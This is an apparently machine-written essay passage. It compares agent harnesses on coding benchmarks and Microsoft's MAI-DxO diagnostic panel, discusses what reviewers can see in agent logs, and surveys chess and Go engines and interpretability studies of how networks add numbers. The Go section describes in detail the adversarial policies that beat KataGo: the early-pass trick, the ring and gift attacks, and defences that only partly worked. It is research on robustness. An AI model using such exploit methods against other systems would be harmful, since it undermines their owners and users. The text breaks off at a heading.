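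Starace also switched the models' reasoning off, whereas Brilliantov and colleagues almost always set it to maximum. A separate planning stage probably helps a model more when it can't plan in its own reasoning first. I expect the gaps would shrink with reasoning on, but nobody has run the test that way.

Software repair looks more like machine-learning engineering. In SWE-bench Verified, a system must fix 500 real problems in Python projects, and hidden tests check each fix. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores by model and harness. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, six harnesses scored between 33.6% and 53.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4, three publicly available harnesses scored between 64.9% and 72.4%. With Opus 4.5, the large OpenHands platform scored 77.6%, mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python, scored 76.8%, and Anthropic's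 own harness scored 80.9%.

The spread narrowed, but by less than it appears to in the data. The spread across two harnesses is usually smaller than across six, the reasoning settings varied, and scores near the top have less room to differ. The benchmark has also become much less useful for comparing current systems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

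On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the same model's score still varies widely between harnesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% with Google's harness and 80.2% with another, and the scores of 14 of 20 models varied by at least ten points. Guo, Hao and colleagues attribute these gaps to how the harnesses present the terminal, manage context, run commands, decide when to stop and recover from errors. Most of these factors concern the model's access to its work, which also mattered most for Malena. However, the submissions weren't controlled experiments, so it's hard to separate the effects of better access from those of better strategy.

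### What repeated calls can do

A simple loop can improve a model even though it contains far less knowledge than the model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) explains this with a route-finding problem. Suppose a model can only answer whether a one-way road leads directly from one town to another. To find out whether a driver can get from town s to town t, a harness keeps a list of the towns reached so far. It queries the model about the roads out of each, adds any new towns to the list, and stops when it reaches t or has no towns left to try. With N towns, this takes at most N² queries and roughly one bit of memory per town.

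Without the harness, the model must process the whole map and answer in one pass. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, has a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it can perform only a fixed number of dependent steps, however large the map is. Gai and colleagues prove that no such model of reasonable size can answer correctly for every map. The proof assumes that NL, a class of problems that includes route-finding, is not contained in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Most complexity theorists believe this, but it has not been proved.

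A chain of thought doesn't take the model beyond TC⁰ if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length n. The number of possible chains is then at most a fixed power of n, so a somewhat larger circuit of fixed depth could check them all in parallel. This argument need not apply to a longer chain, because the model can use its own text as the list of towns.

The team's experiments fit this account. The researchers trained small models to imitate complete records of a harness at work on tasks such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A student model the same size as the one inside the harness never matched the combined system, even with more examples or more training, but larger students did. A same-size student could match a simpler harness that only deleted a few symbols after an error and tried again, at least on familiar kinds of problem.

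On arithmetic expressions that take 20 steps to simplify, a model trained to write only the first few steps did far worse alone than with a harness that checked each step. A model trained to write 19 or 20 steps did as well as the first model did with the harness.

The same gap appeared in competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, solved about 31% of the problems in one attempt. A harness that collected 64 attempts and merged them four at a time, using 85 calls in all, raised this to 43.6%. After being trained to write out the whole process itself, the model reached only about 36%, but a student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

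This is limited evidence about larger systems. The students learned by imitation, and reinforcement learning might find a shorter method than the one in the records. The theorem also concerns the hardest maps, and most real tasks may need much less search.

The argument also doesn't favour MLEvolve over Malena, because Malena calls its model repeatedly and stores its results in files, which makes it a harness in the theorem's sense too. The argument helps explain why an environment with files and commands makes such a difference, but it doesn't show that people should decide the order of the calls once the model has that environment.

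### Microsoft's panel of diagnostic roles

Prescribed steps still seem to help a strong model in at least one medical system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). It asks questions and orders tests in a simulated case until it is ready to name a disease. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, describes how one language model plays the system's five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases. The second picks up to three tests per round, preferring those that would distinguish between the candidates. The third, the Challenger, looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. The fourth can veto expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

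In October 2026 Microsoft published results in *Science* on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed about 83% of them correctly, compared with about 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On a separate set of emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026) and physicians scored 47% (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, October 2026).

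The physicians' scores do not show whether the panel helps, since the model might have outscored them without it. The physicians' scores also depend heavily on the conditions. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported a best accuracy of 85% for an earlier version, more than four times the physicians' rate. In the 2026 study, the ratio was a little over two.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the 2025 preprint by Nori and colleagues behind that announcement, does compare the panel with the underlying model alone. That model, OpenAI's o3, was right in 78.6% of cases on its own and about 80% with the panel, which also cut the cost of diagnosis by roughly 70%. A version set up for maximum accuracy reached 85.5%, but it combined several panels, so some of its gain may have come from more attempts. On these figures, the panel's clearest benefit was that it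 ordered tests more sensibly. In *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (2026), Yusuf Yeşil, a physician who writes about medical AI, reaches a similar view of the 2026 results, that coordination raises accuracy but the underlying model contributes most of it.

A case from the *Science* paper shows how the panel can help. A patient had months of falls, weak legs and bruising, along with bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered several tests and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's gastric bypass and low fruit intake, then confirmed scurvy with a vitamin C test.

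GPT-5 surely knew what scurvy was, so the panel didn't supply missing knowledge. The researchers also found that GPT-5 or o3, working alone, had stuck to an early guess in some other cases, which is the error the Challenger is meant to catch. A bad idea in machine-learning engineering soon produces a bad score, whereas a wrong diagnosis can look plausible through several rounds of tests. That may be why a required second look helps more in diagnosis, but confirming this would require rerunning the cases without the Challenger.

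The study was done entirely in simulation and did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study with a US medical centre in which real patients will use the system.

### What a reviewer can see and stop

With a fixed workflow, a reviewer knows in advance where to look. MAI-DxO's ranked list shows when the system began considering scurvy and what scurvy displaced. Because every test order passes through the same step, a hospital could require a doctor's approval there. MLEvolve similarly keeps a tree of programs, each with a parent and a score, and its rule for choosing among them is ordinary code.

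A free session is harder to follow than a fixed workflow. To see how Malena searched, Brilliantov and colleagues saved its code at intervals and had GLM 5.2 label the techniques in each version. They found that it built one general program, kept trying unusual techniques and began combining models late in the session, roughly as a good competitor does. But they learned this afterwards, through another model's judgment, whereas MLEvolve's shift from exploring to refining is specified in its source code.

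The usefulness of a log depends on what the harness requires the agent to record. AiScientist instructs its agent to compare candidates before submitting. In one run, the agent recorded that a combination of two models had scored 0.944, against 0.942 and 0.938 for the models separately, which is what a reviewer would want to know. Only a minority of runs contain a structured record of the decision, because no code enforces the instruction.

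Many useful controls don't depend on prescribing a strategy, so a team could let the model plan its own work and still keep rules about what it may run. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for programming. OpenAI's Codex checks commands against written rules, has a model review requests for approval and confines programs to a restricted part of the computer. Mini-SWE-agent limits only cost and the number of steps. Its reported SWE-bench scores are in the same range as those of far larger harnesses, so one can infer almost nothing about these protections from a benchmark score.

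The model's reasoning within each call remains opaque. MLEvolve's selection rule is transparent, but a language model reads each score from the program's printed output, and if it misreads one, the rule can pick the wrong program. The log records the Challenger's objections, but when the Challenger raises none, the log doesn't show why. The Challenger also uses the same model as the role it is supposed to challenge. If that model has a blind spot about some disease, all five roles probably share it, and the log will show them agreeing.

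## Chess and Go: superhuman play that can still be beaten

Blind spots like the one MAI-DxO's roles may share are easier to find in board games, because a researcher can make a program play thousands of games and the rules determine who won each one. The two approaches have also competed directly in chess, where programmers spent decades writing rules for judging positions before training replaced those rules.

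### Search and evaluation

A game program such as Deep Blue has two main parts, a search and an evaluation. The search can rarely reach the end of the game, so it has to stop earlier, and the evaluation scores each position where it stopped.

In older chess programs, people wrote the evaluation. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the one in the 2016 version of Stockfish, an open-source program. It was a weighted sum,

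v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …,

where each φ measures one feature of the position s, such as material (the pieces each side has left), pawn structure or king safety, and each w is that feature's weight. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Suppose an extra pawn counts for 1, a pair of bishops for 0.5 and an exposed king for −0.8. If White has all three, the position scores +0.7 for White, and a player who disagrees can point to the number that looks wrong.

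The sum is only accurate in quiet positions, so Stockfish first plays out any pending captures and checks. Its search skips many moves. If one move keeps the game level and the first reply it examines to another move wins Stockfish's queen, it can reject the second move without examining other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the result of the search. Other shortcuts rely on chess knowledge and can cause errors. One assumes that making a move is better than passing, which is nearly always true but false in some endgames.

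DeepMind's AlphaZero has a neural network in place of the weighted sum. For each position, the network gives a probability for every legal move and an estimate v of the game's result. Its search, inherited from the earlier AlphaGo Zero, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search that repeatedly follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a)/(1 + N(s, a)).

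Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 0.4 that the search has tried seven times gets a bonus proportional to 0.05, while an untried move with a probability of 0.1 gets a bonus twice as large.

The network trains on games that the program plays against itself, by minimising

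(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The first term brings the estimate v closer to the actual result z. The second brings the network's move probabilities p closer to π, the share of the search's effort given to each move, and the third keeps the weights θ small. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training the network to imitate it makes the next search stronger. People wrote the search procedure in both programs, but they decided what makes a position good only in Stockfish.

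### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without any human games. After three days of training, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0 (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). Each side had two hours, and AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 TPUs (Google's AI processors), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

The 100–0 score is less informative about human knowledge than it looks. AlphaGo Lee was also a learned system, although it began by imitating human games, and it used an older network design. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested both designs on the same data and found that two changes to the network each added about 600 rating points. People made those changes, which are the kind of human contribution Brooks wanted to count.

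AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but also used human games and hand-made features. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the whole program, so much of the program's strength still came from search.

AlphaZero applied the method to chess, where it played two matches against Stockfish:

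| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Time | One minute per move | Three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processing | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions already analysed | 1 GB | 32 GB |

Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, collected reactions to the first match. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected that a fixed minute per move disabled Stockfish's rules for spending extra time at critical moments. He also said that the version was a year old, ran with far more threads than anyone had properly tested, and had much too little memory for that many threads. He expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that Stockfish was running on something like his laptop while AlphaZero had a supercomputer.

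The second match addressed most of these criticisms. ChessBase, a chess news site, lists the larger memory and a database of solved endgames among the improvements. Romstad was partly right, as draws rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero still won clearly, but its lead fell from about 100 points to about 52 by the standard Elo formula. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that it also beat a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, and won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

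The hardware complaint is harder to settle, because the two programs run well on different kinds of chip. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. Silver and colleagues compare one of AlphaZero's four TPUs with a high-end graphics card, so it played on far less than a supercomputer. Training, however, took about nine hours on more than 5,000 TPUs.

AlphaZero also beat Elmo, a champion program for shogi (Japanese chess), in 91.2% of games. The same training method worked for different games, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well.

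### How Stockfish gave up its hand-written evaluation

AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in its search and hardware as well as its evaluation, so we can't tell from their matches how much the learned evaluation contributed. Stockfish's developers later ran something much closer to a controlled experiment. On 6 August 2020 they added a small neural network, NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), alongside the hand-written evaluation. A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

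Stockfish gained around 100 rating points, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*. That corresponds to scoring 64% against the old version, about as well as AlphaZero did in its first match. Unlike AlphaZero, the new version kept the rest of the program largely the same, so most of the gain came from the network.

For a while Stockfish used both evaluations. It used the network when material was fairly even and the hand-written sum when one side was well ahead, where a rougher, faster evaluation is good enough. This made the program up to 10% faster and added about 20 points. Version 16.1 then removed the hand-written evaluation. The Stockfish team reports a gain of up to 27 points for that release, but it also included a new network design, so the effect of the removal alone is unclear. The release also added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, so Stockfish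 still uses a faster evaluation in one-sided positions, but that evaluation is now learned.

People still write Stockfish's search. In version 18, the developers refined it to correct the program's evaluations using patterns found during the search, and they redesigned the network's inputs to include which pieces are under threat. They train the network on over 100 billion positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish still dominates computer chess tournaments.

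This history supports Sutton's bitter lesson for position evaluation. But the strongest chess program still combines learned parts with hand-designed ones, which contain plenty of chess knowledge.

### What people have recovered from the networks

When Stockfish's developers removed its weighted-sum evaluation, they also removed the code for king safety. Researchers have tried to find out whether learned players contain anything equivalent.

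*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) uses probes to search for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. A probe is a simple model trained to predict something, such as whether a king is in danger, from the numbers inside the network. Probes could predict many human chess concepts accurately, though AlphaZero was trained without human games. Many of these concepts became predictable at around the stage of training when its opening play was developing quickly. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. The paper discusses the limits of the method.

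Experiments on Leela's network provide stronger evidence because they intervene in its calculation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) tests whether the network considers future moves when it runs without search. The experiments used tactical puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to solve without looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's internal values at one square of the board at a time. Changing the square where a later move in the solution would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Disabling a single connection that carried information between the relevant squares also had an unusually large effect on the correct move.

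So the network seems to have learned a kind of search that nobody wrote. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network holds information about positions up to seven moves ahead and processes several lines of play together. The behavior varied a lot with the position. Jenner and colleagues say they can't describe the exact algorithm, so their finding is still far from a readable procedure.

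Finding the mechanism also isn't enough to predict when the network will follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these experiments on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network appears to find the right move partway through its calculation and then drop it. The paper attributes this to learned preferences that override the look-ahead.

Another group tried to teach people what AlphaZero had learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) shows that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. The researchers extracted concepts from the network without deciding in advance what to look for, and collected positions that illustrated each one. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied these positions and got better at choosing moves in positions involving the same concepts.

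Four players are too few to show how well this would work for others, and very few people could learn from such examples at all. The grandmasters also learned from positions rather than from a written rule, and people can learn a method this way without making it any easier to inspect.

### Beating KataGo

None of this work would have revealed the weakness that researchers found in KataGo in 2022. KataGo was then the strongest publicly available Go program. It learns mainly by self-play, like AlphaZero, and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it.

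The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could feed any position into KataGo's network and use the output to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker secured one corner and left stray stones in the areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed as if it had already won, and the attacker passed too. Under the computer rules, KataGo scored no points for those areas because the stray stones were still there. The team then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker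 lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The team then trained an attacker against this protected version, and it found a weakness that was much harder to fix. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it (its liberties). The new attacker places a small group, lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe, and typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until a move or so before it loses the whole ring.

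The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer. The attacker otherwise plays very badly and loses to amateurs, who can easily deal with the rings.

People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public Go server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat any opponent. Other players have since used the ring against several other top programs.

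KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information along the group, and doesn't detect when that information has gone all the way round a ring. It would then count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on positions with and without a complete ring and found large differences in a few channels of one late layer. The error may show up most strongly there, but they did not establish that it starts there.

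### The limited success of defences

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-picked ring positions. Within months KataGo almost never lost to the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it soon won 47% of games using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer KataGo networks and two other defences. In the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which combines information across the board in a different way. These are the results from both studies:

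| Version of the program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | Adjusted ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Adjusted ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
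| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ring from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ring from a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adjusted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. KataGo makes this mistake even though its inputs mark the moves that are illegal for this reason.

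The defences helped somewhat. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one attack also takes little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. But the protection hardly generalises. People see the different rings as minor variations on one idea and defend against them all in the same way, whereas KataGo had to learn them almost one at a time.

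The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that the older type of network causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds rings on purpose. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so the current one may be harder to beat.

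### Whether hand-written programs fail less

The KataGo experiments don't include a hand-written Go program of similar strength, and none existed. GNU Go, a traditional program, plays at the level of a moderate amateur, and Wang and colleagues cite ratings that put it about 2,100 points below a version of AlphaZero. Many club players could beat GNU Go with ordinary play, so it can hardly be called more reliable than KataGo, which loses to strange play.

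In chess, hand-written evaluations could be confidently wrong too. The grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave noticed in the first AlphaZero match that Stockfish would rate its position as fine for about twenty moves while it was losing. Matthew Sadler, another grandmaster, says similarly in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) that traditional engines can play aimlessly when they can't calculate a solution. These failures came against very strong opposition, though, and nothing in those games looks as absurd as losing a ring of stones in Go that a beginner could save.

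The case for hand-written procedures is stronger for repair, because retraining a network on examples of a fault does not guarantee a fix. The passing rule worked in every test. KataGo also has hand-written help with ladders, long zigzag chases that beginners learn early but that AlphaGo Zero picked up surprisingly late. Ladders involve so few choices of move that ordinary code can easily work out the result, which KataGo then gives to its network. Stockfish's developers could likewise track down and fix a rare fault in version 18 that involved a combination of repeated positions, pins and an unusual pawn capture.

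But people can write a repair only if they know about the fault and can state it exactly. KataGo already received liberty counts from hand-written code, yet it still misjudged the rings. Repairs can also cause new problems. The passing rule made KataGo play on long after a game was decided, which annoys human opponents, and Wang and colleagues found that it created another vulnerability.

Search, which people also wrote, gave more general protection. Wang and colleagues took ten positions where KataGo, after searching 1,600 positions, had made a losing move against an early attacker. When it searched 500,000, it found a winning move in eight of the ten. But a later attacker learned to set deeper traps. In five positions from games against that attacker, KataGo still chose a losing move after searching a billion positions.

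A fairer test of learned and hand-written evaluation would train attackers in the same way against both, with the same search behind each. Stockfish 16 would suit this well because it can run with either evaluation. In *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, Pohl played 14,000 games with the hand-written version to measure its strength against 14 ordinary opponents. Those games don't measure how well it would withstand an opponent trained to exploit it. If such an opponent succeeded, the developers could at least see which term in the hand-written evaluation's weighted sum had gone wrong.

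## Addition inside neural networks: reading a learned algorithm

Researchers found signs of look-ahead in Leela's chess network, but they could not write down its algorithm. Addition is easier to study. In the short procedure taught in schools, you add each column of digits and carry a one when the total reaches ten. A few lines of algebra prove that this gives the right answer for numbers of any length. A neural network trained on examples of sums starts with no such procedure, so researchers can ask what it learned and how much they can prove about it.

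### A network that adds by turning

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where numbers wrap around after 112 as the hours on a clock do after 12. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which is 17 more than 113, so the answer is 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

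The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on unseen pairs, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. It began to get nearly all the unseen pairs right only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

The network had learned to treat each number as an angle. For some whole number k, called a frequency, it places the number n at kn/113 turns around a circle. With k = 14, 50 lands at 700/113 turns. Whole turns make no difference, so this is the same as 22/113 of a turn, or about 70°. Similarly, 80 lands at about 328°. Adding the two angles gives 398°, which is the same as 38°, the angle for 17.

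The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't add the angles directly. It has to combine them with the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

It then scores every candidate answer c by how closely c's angle matches the angle of the sum. Ignoring some small differences in weight, the score is

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the sum runs over the five frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

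For 50 + 80 modulo 113, the correct answer, 17, scores 1 at each of the five frequencies, for a total of 5. Its neighbours 16 and 18 total about −2, and the closest rivals, 1 and 33, total about 2.6. A single frequency would separate the candidates much less clearly. With k = 14 alone, the wrong answers 9 and 25 would score 0.998 against 1 for the correct one, and a little noise could reverse the order. Each frequency has different near misses, so only the correct answer scores well on all five and gets the highest total.

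### Testing the explanation by changing the network

A formula can fit a network's outputs without describing how the network works, so Nanda and colleagues looked for evidence inside the network. The values representing the network's inputs consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and its later parts made significant use of five. Of the 512 neurons (units that each output one number), 433 closely followed a formula involving a single frequency. The scoring formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

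The most convincing tests changed the network. When the team replaced the outputs of those 433 neurons with values from the formulas, accuracy stayed the same. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores seriously hurt performance, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five frequencies reduced the network's loss, a measure of how little probability it gives the right answers, by 70%, so the part of the scores that the explanation left out was, if anything, making the network slightly worse.

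Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to work out what happened during training. The circular method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, but test scores showed almost no sign of this because accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. Accuracy jumped only when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

### Similar networks with different algorithms

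Networks trained on this task don't all learn the same method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes similar networks trained to add modulo 59. Some used the method above, which the paper calls the Clock, and others used a method it calls the Pizza.

The Pizza also places the two numbers on a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between them. This midpoint lies inside the circle, and the slice it falls in shows what the sum is. For each frequency k, the score of candidate c is

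|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59).

The second factor is the same as in the Clock. The first depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle. When they lie on nearly opposite sides, their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices meet, and every candidate scores close to zero, which makes the correct answer hard to identify.

The network makes up for this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six.

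Which method a network learns depends partly on its design. The Clock must multiply values from the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in its input. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which the network's other layers can easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues gradually reduced the role of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from the Clock to the Pizza. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks placed numbers on circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did.

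A Clock network and a Pizza network can both answer every sum correctly, so accuracy doesn't show which method a network uses. When the team isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in its scores, while the Pizza formula explained 99%. A researcher who had tested only the Clock formula might have seen a fairly good fit and accepted the wrong explanation.

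In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the two methods are versions of one more general algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that you can identify a whole number below 91 from its remainders on division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In a network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and only one number belongs to all the groups.

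The team found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, and the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The idea may apply more widely, since *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures.

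If McCracken and colleagues are right, researchers examining a new network already know roughly what to look for, which would save a lot of work. But the differences between the methods still help predict mistakes. A damaged Pizza network will tend to fail on numbers opposite each other, whereas a Clock network has no particular difficulty with them.

### Partial rules in language models

These small networks only do addition. A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text, so its method could be much messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that each make some answers more likely.

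"Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics" uses 226 − 68 = 158 in Llama3-8B as its main example. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to features such as whether the first number is even. No single neuron picks out 158, but many of them raise its score, so it ends up with the highest.

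To find the relevant neurons, the team swapped in internal values from a different problem, one part of the model at a time, and measured how much the answer changed. A small set of parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough. The team matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule.

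The model's accuracy averaged 95%. Switching off the neurons for one type of rule lowered it by about 29 points on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. The model still got most answers right, which is consistent with the idea that several rules support each answer.

The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because a neuron counted as matching a rule if its overlap with the rule's problems exceeded 60%, and because people chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons. The 96% comes only from problems the model got right, so it is little help in explaining the model's errors.

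When the team looked at the errors separately, they found that the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. This is consistent with the bag of heuristics, but nobody could use it to predict which sums Llama3-8B will get wrong. With column addition, by contrast, a teacher can often tell from a child's wrong answer that the child forgot to carry.

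### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and found an algorithm much closer to the Clock. On all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

The models represent a number n partly by its size and partly by its position on four circles, which have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together these amount to nine values:

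n, and cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this structure a generalised helix, because a circle combined with a steadily increasing value traces a helix. A number's position on the circle with period 10 gives its last digit, and its position on the circle with period 2 shows whether it is even.

Using more than one circle helps because a network's internal values are noisy. On the circle with period 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so 95 is easily confused with 94. On the circle with period 10, they are 36° apart. A rough reading of the first circle and a reliable reading of the second are enough to identify 95.

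To test whether GPT-J relies on the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the first number changed, then inserted a nine-value reconstruction of the original number. This raised the correct answer's score about 86% as much as inserting the model's full internal values did. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it only 37% as much. The helix did less well on other tasks, such as whole-number division, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

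Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention brings the two helices together, mainly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and the later layers turn it into an answer. When they replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with values from fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. But they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, which they suspect uses the trigonometric identities. Because this step is the core of the Clock, the evidence that GPT-J uses the Clock is incomplete.

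The two studies disagree less about what the neurons do than about how to describe them and whether the pieces of the mechanism fit together closely enough to count as a single algorithm. The activity of a neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 can be described as a rule or as a wave with period 10. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is less obviously periodic, although part of a slow wave would look similar. Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves are involved and consider them one part of a larger mechanism. Finding the missing step in GPT-J would probably do more to settle whether there is a single algorithm than measuring more neurons.

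### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

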